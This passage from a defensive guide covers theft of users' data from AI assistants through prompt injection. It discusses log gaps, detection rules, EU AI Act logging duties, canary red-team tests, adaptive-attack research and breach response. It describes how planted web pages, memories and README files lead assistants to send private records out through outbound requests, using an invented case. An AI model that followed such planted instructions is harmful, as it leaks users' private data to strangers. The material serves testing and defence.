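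Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on August 17, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. The company did not assign a public vulnerability number and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Organisations that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have incomplete logs and cannot tell which entries are missing.

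The flaw suggests that what Copilot put in its reply affected what the log recorded. If the file store made the record when it opened the file, the record would not depend on the reply. A customer can test for such gaps by asking an assistant to read a harmless file in a dozen different ways through each app, then counting the log entries.

### Detection rules and false alarms

A detection rule searches the log for a pattern and alerts someone. Most patterns that a theft produces also have innocent causes.

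| Pattern | Innocent cause | Theft it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound request with no matching tool call | Software update; missing log entry | Theft through an approved tool |
| Private records in context, then a first-time destination | A new doctor or supplier | Theft through a familiar service |
| Memory from an outside source, then an outbound request | A saved recipe, then a shopping order | Theft within one session |
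| Many pages opened on one small site | Detailed research | Theft of a short secret |
| Many old conversations opened in an hour | A user looking for something | A patient thief |

Microsoft's guide treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as unusual enough to check, but TechInformed notes that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce that many. A thief could also stay under a fixed hourly limit by keeping to 49 events an hour, which adds up to 1,176 in a day. An operator should therefore also count the number of different records accessed per day and per week.

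Combining patterns in one rule reduces false alarms. Suppose that, of 10,000 conversations a day, 2% contact a new destination. Alerting on all of them would produce 200 alerts a day, or 50 hours of work if each takes 15 minutes to check. Suppose also that 30% of conversations have private records in context and 5% load a memory from an outside source. If the three conditions were unrelated, only three conversations a day would meet them all, which is about 45 minutes of work. In practice, people who use many features are likely to meet several conditions at once, so an operator should measure the alert rate on old logs before switching the rule on.

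The combined rule would catch the theft from Dana but miss a theft by someone who signed in with her password. The operator still needs separate rules for the web app, exports and staff access.

The order and timing of events can make a rule more precise. One rule in Microsoft's guide matches when an alert that a model's reply contained a credential is followed within an hour by someone listing access keys or changing a deployment. That sequence suggests that someone is using the credential. The guide advises replacing an exposed credential even if nothing follows, because a lack of later activity doesn't show that it is safe. It also treats Copilot's jailbreak flag as a possible attack to investigate. An automatic response should be easy to reverse, such as pausing the session's outbound actions, because many affected users will have done nothing wrong.

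### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The law firm Cooley includes systems used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance among its examples. An assistant that an employer uses to rank job applicants could be high-risk, but a general assistant is not high-risk merely because it stores private conversations.

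Three articles set out the duties:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
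- **Article 26** places the same minimum on deployers for the logs under *their* control.

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month period. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Someone using an assistant for purely personal purposes is not a deployer.

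These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates that now apply:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

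Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection.

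The Act gives little guidance on designing a log that can reveal a theft. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. For other systems, a log could help monitor accuracy and bias but still omit every outbound request.

Deployers also need to check the retention periods of the tools they rely on. OpenAI's 30 days is far short of the six-month minimum. Microsoft has a paid option that keeps audit records of other companies' AI apps for 180 days, which is also too short because any six calendar months contain at least 181 days. A deployer who needs either set of records to meet the minimum would have to export them before they expire.

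## Testing the controls and responding to a theft

An operator that has closed the known outbound channels and built a log still doesn't know whether these controls work together. A new app may lack the address check, or a staff tool may load images that the main product blocks. The operator can test this most directly by attacking one of its own systems, loaded with fake data, and counting what gets out.

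### Setting up a canary test

The test uses dummy accounts with invented histories, in a copy of the product with the same apps, connectors and settings as the live one. The tester plants a different canary in every store on the inventory, including chat history, saved files, memory and connected services, so that a leaked canary can be traced to its store. Before starting, the tester searches each store to confirm that its canary is there, because a summariser may have dropped it.

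The canaries should resemble several kinds of private data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested a fictitious banking agent with various models. When an attack succeeded, most models still withheld passwords but disclosed other personal details. They were more likely to leak a password when the attacker also asked for one or two other details. A test that plants only fake passwords could therefore make an assistant look safer than it is, so the tester should add invented phone numbers, addresses and diagnoses.

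To receive leaked data as a thief would, the tester also needs a web server, a mailbox and a domain-name server under the operator's control, plus a second account that can open shared documents. *Silent Egress* (2026) counts leaks from observed network traffic because data can leave through a tool call without appearing in the assistant's reply. The receivers should keep everything that arrives, since a model may reword a canary or encode it in the order of its requests.

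The tester then pairs every entry point with every outbound channel. The entry points might be a web page, an email, a shared file, a tool description, a link containing a prompt and a memory planted in an earlier session. With eight outbound channels, these six entry points make 48 pairs. Each trial should continue through a second message and a new session, because some attacks take effect only then.

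It helps to record how far each trial got. These are invented results for one pair:

| Stage reached | Trials, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Hostile text entered the context window | 300 |
| The model followed it | 24 |
| The model put a canary in an outbound request | 9 |
| A canary reached the receiver | 0 |

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant, made a similar distinction. It counted attacks that made the assistant call its email tool correctly, and separately counted those that also got past the detector. Many attacks produced the correct call but did not get past the detector. In the invented example, the third row shows that nine canaries would have left if the outbound rule had failed, even though the last row alone would look like a perfect result.

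A result of zero can also mean that the test is broken. The tester should run each pair with the outbound rule off, in an isolated copy that can reach only the receiver, and confirm that a canary arrives. If the model won't make the request, a script can make it instead.

### What 300 trials without a leak can show

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no leaks in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

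p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If a test of 300 trials produces no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the true leak rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would show no leaks less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. A single leak in the 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

A 1% success rate is not low for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

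| Trials without a leak | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Almost certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Testers can easily overestimate how many independent trials they have. If a tester writes 30 attack texts and runs each one ten times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the text, the 300 runs give little more information than 30 independent trials. The upper bound is closer to 9.5% than to 1%. Spreading 300 trials over 48 pairs leaves about six for each, which gives a bound of 39% for any one pair.

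Six trials per pair are still worth running as a first pass. If a channel leaks half the time, the chance of missing it in six trials is under 2%. Running 300 trials for every pair would take 14,400 in total, so the operator might run that many only for pairs that involve the most private stores or depend most on the model's judgement.

Rules enforced outside the model need a different test. In the invented example, the outbound rule received only nine requests and stopped them all, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. A better test assumes that an attacker has fully taken over the model, and uses a script to send every kind of request directly to the rule. A fixed rule should treat identical requests the same way, so testing different kinds of requests matters more than repeating the same ones.

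### Why a persistent attacker has better odds

The calculation assumes that the hundredth attempt has the same chance of success as the first. A real attacker learns from the first 99.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. Some defences that performed best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That figure comes from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so it doesn't predict the rate for a commercial assistant, but it does show that a good result against fixed attacks may mean little. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with almost perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. It recommends giving human testers full details of the defences.

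Attackers also improve as AI models improve, so an operator should repeat old tests when stronger attacking models come out. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested increasingly capable models as attackers, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The defending models' resistance fell as the attackers became stronger. It fell further when the attacker could read the defender's reasoning, which is a good reason to hide that reasoning from outsiders. The attacking system also kept a database of strategies, and updating it during the test helped with later scenarios. In a smaller comparison, an existing attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios and the adaptive attacker succeeded in 6, using at most 25 queries to the defender. Those counts are too small for a precise comparison.

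Controls outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery, held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but that number would be misleading because the attacks were not independent. A filter on replies would also miss a canary sent out in a web request.

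*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, another defence that works outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded against it 4.2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 2.6%. However, the researchers used only one handmade adaptive attack and ran the test three times. They call the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive rather than conclusive.

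A percentage alone is therefore a poor summary of an adaptive test. The report should also state which model carried out the attack, what information it had about the defences, how many rounds it had and whether it could use lessons from one scenario in the next. For example, "no success in 500 rounds by an attacker that had our rules" is more informative than "a success rate below 1%".

### What the benchmarks count as a leak

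Published benchmarks can help an operator choose a model, but they measure different things. In the banking study, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average across 16 tasks, and some defences reduced that to zero. Across an extended set of 48 tasks, the average was about 15%, but none of the benchmark's built-in defences stopped every leak. Attacks worked best on tasks that already involved extracting data or authorising something, because the attacker's request resembled the user's. An assistant that regularly searches old conversations does similar work. The study measured theft of data the agent saw during one task, so it does not show how much of a long stored history an attacker could take.

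*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) hid instructions in README files, which explain how to install and use software. Its main experiments counted files that actually left the computer. Its comparison of different models, on 150 documents, instead counted any call to a function that would leak private data, even if the test environment would have blocked the leak. This second measure shows how readily a model obeys planted instructions. It is not comparable to a leak rate from a test that used a receiver, because a product with good outbound controls could score high on this measure and still have a leak rate of zero.

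### Testing deletion and the log

The same canaries can extend the deletion test described earlier. After searching the stores for the deleted conversations, the tester repeats the attacks. If a canary from one of those conversations reaches the receiver, a copy has survived somewhere the assistant can read. The attacks can therefore reveal a store that the search missed because it was not in the inventory.

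To test the log, the tester compares it with the receiver's list of arrivals. The outbound rule has to be off for these runs, or there would be nothing to compare. If 300 canaries arrived and the log has entries for only 297, three thefts left no record. Even if all 300 matched, the log could still be missing about 1% of requests. The tester should compare them separately for each channel, because a log might capture every tool call but no domain-name lookups.

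A colleague who did not run the test should then try to reconstruct one theft from the log alone. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as practical drills in log analysis and containment. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open.

### The order of the response

Some obvious first responses to a confirmed theft destroy evidence, and others leave the thief connected. The sequence below uses as its example the invented theft from Dana, in which a web page about diets planted a memory that later made her assistant send data from her transcripts to an outside form.

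1. **Preserve the logs.** The operator suspends automatic deletion and copies the logs, the memory store and the affected sessions to separate storage. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making these copies before containment. They should include the model's original output, because the model may not produce the same text again. If copying will take hours, the operator should suspend deletion and move on while it runs. A service with 10,000 conversations a day receives another 417 every hour.
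2. **Cut outbound access.** Blocking the form's address is not enough, since the planted instruction may name a second destination. The operator pauses all outbound tools for the affected accounts. The assistant can still answer questions from what it already holds.
3. **Revoke tokens and connectors.** The thief may have copied a credential from a transcript or a connected service. The operator ends every active session and cancels each connector's access at the connected service as well as in the assistant.
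4. **Quarantine the memory.** The software stops loading suspect entries but keeps them for investigators. The Coalition's short-term measures for assistants with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Doing either before step 1 could erase the instruction that explains the theft.
5. **Find the entry point.** Investigators trace the planted memory to its source and search every user's records for the same source. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre notes that an AI incident can look like an ordinary account compromise while leaving different evidence. The source may also be outside the approved product. Microsoft (2026) works through a scenario in which an injection arrives through an AI tool that the organisation has not approved.
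6. **Bound what the thief took.** Investigators establish the least and the most that could have left, and whose data it was.
7. **Remove the planted memories.** The operator deletes them from every affected account, together with any summaries the software made from them, and adds them to the list of deletions to apply when restoring a backup.
8. **Restore and retest.** The tester repeats the original attack with canaries, then tries the same entry point with the other outbound channels. Features return in stages, with closer monitoring than usual.

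Investigators may want an AI model to summarise the logs, but the Coalition warns that attackers can target such tools too. The model could follow a copy of the planted instruction in the logs, so it should run in an isolated environment with no way to send data out.

### Why a theft can outlast the chat

A user who suspects a theft will probably delete the strange conversation and change the password, but neither step deals with everything a thief may have left behind or copied.

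| What keeps the theft going | Deleting the chat | Changing the password | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory | Works only if the product also deletes memories made from the chat | No effect | Deleting the memory and anything derived from it |
| Stolen login token | No effect | Works only if the service also ends existing sessions | Ending every session |
| Stolen connector token | No effect | Usually no effect, since another service issued it | Revoking it at that service |
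| Malicious tool or browser extension | No effect | No effect | Removing it |
| Intruder at a vendor | No effect on copies already sent | No effect | Sending the vendor no more data |

Deleting the chat can remove the only record of the page that planted the memory. An operator's help page should tell users to report the conversation first, and support staff should be able to preserve it before the user deletes it.

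### Establishing whose data was taken

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* is an early published account of how a provider did this. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's chats in their history. They may also have been able to see the first message of another user's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. No attacker was involved. OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and many users' requests shared the same connections to it. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user whose request used it. A server change OpenAI made at 1 a.m. on March 20 greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

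OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and sent a patch to the maintainers of the open-source library that contained the bug. It also added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. While investigating, it found that the same bug might have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Some of it was in confirmation emails that went to the wrong people, and some appeared on an account page.

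OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the affected subscribers and contacted them. In its account, it distinguished people whose data might have been visible from those whose data someone actually saw, and believed the second group was extremely small. It said earlier exposure was possible, but it had confirmed none. The account gives no figure for exposed chat titles or first messages. Among other repairs, OpenAI improved its logging to detect the problem and confirm that it had stopped, which suggests that the original logs were not fully adequate for either purpose.

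Notion faced a harder problem after the 2026 theft of its customers' chats from Fireworks AI. The transcripts lacked author labels, which made them less useful to the thief but also makes it difficult to name every affected person. Notion could not have used its contract with Fireworks to estimate the loss, because Fireworks had broken it. An operator in that position needs its own record of which conversations it sent to each vendor and when. It is safest to assume that the thief could have taken every conversation on that record, except those the vendor can prove it deleted.

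### The 72-hour rule

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it reports after 72 hours, it must explain the delay.

The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the theft happens. In its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation can carry out a short investigation first, but it has to start promptly. In Dana's case, the alert about a blocked request might not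 be enough to establish that certainty, but the log entry showing that an earlier request went out while her transcripts were in the context window probably would be.

If the breach happens at a vendor, the vendor must tell the operator without undue delay, and the operator counts as aware once the vendor has told it. The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours for the vendor, so the contract should set one. A large vendor may have to inform thousands of operators about the same incident.

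The report an operator files within 72 hours can give approximate numbers of people and records, with details following in phases. The EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that later proves not to be a breach, so an operator who is unsure has little reason to wait. An operator who fails to report can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

The operator must tell the people affected about a breach only if it is likely to put them at *high* risk. This higher threshold is meant to spare people from too many warnings. The theft of a diagnosis would probably meet it, unlike the theft of a recipe. The notice should tell people how to protect themselves, for example by replacing a password they pasted into a chat. If the thief copied only properly encrypted transcripts and the key is safe, the operator may not have to notify anyone. That exemption doesn't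 help after a prompt injection, because the assistant sends the thief decrypted text.

The EU may relax these rules. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting reports to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states' negotiating position, agreed on October 21, 2026, also includes 96 hours, according to DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that talks will begin only after the Parliament agrees its own position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. Other countries have their own deadlines, and every US state has its own notification law.

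### How missing logs enlarge the list

The number of people who may need a notice depends heavily on the logs. Suppose the page that attacked Dana's assistant had 4,000 other visitors among the service's 500,000 users with memory switched on. The page planted a memory in 300 of those visitors' accounts, and 40 of those accounts later sent data to the form. The table shows how many users, excluding Dana, the operator could not rule out.

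| Records the operator lacks | Users it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Outbound requests | 300 |
| Outbound requests and memory writes | 4,000 |
| Outbound requests, memory writes and page visits | 500,000 |

The GDPR does not automatically require a notice to all 500,000 people, because the duty depends on whether the breach is likely to put people at high risk. An operator without the records has to make that judgement for everyone at once. Notifying nobody would leave 40 people unaware that a stranger has their medical history, but notifying everyone would send nearly all the warnings to people who lost nothing, and many recipients may ignore the next one.

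DataGuidance describes a fictional example from European guidance in which an attacker encrypts a hospital's data and demands a ransom. The hospital has logs of all data leaving its network, including email, so it can check whether the attacker also took a copy. An assistant's operator can do the same only if its logs cover every outbound channel and go back to the start of the theft.
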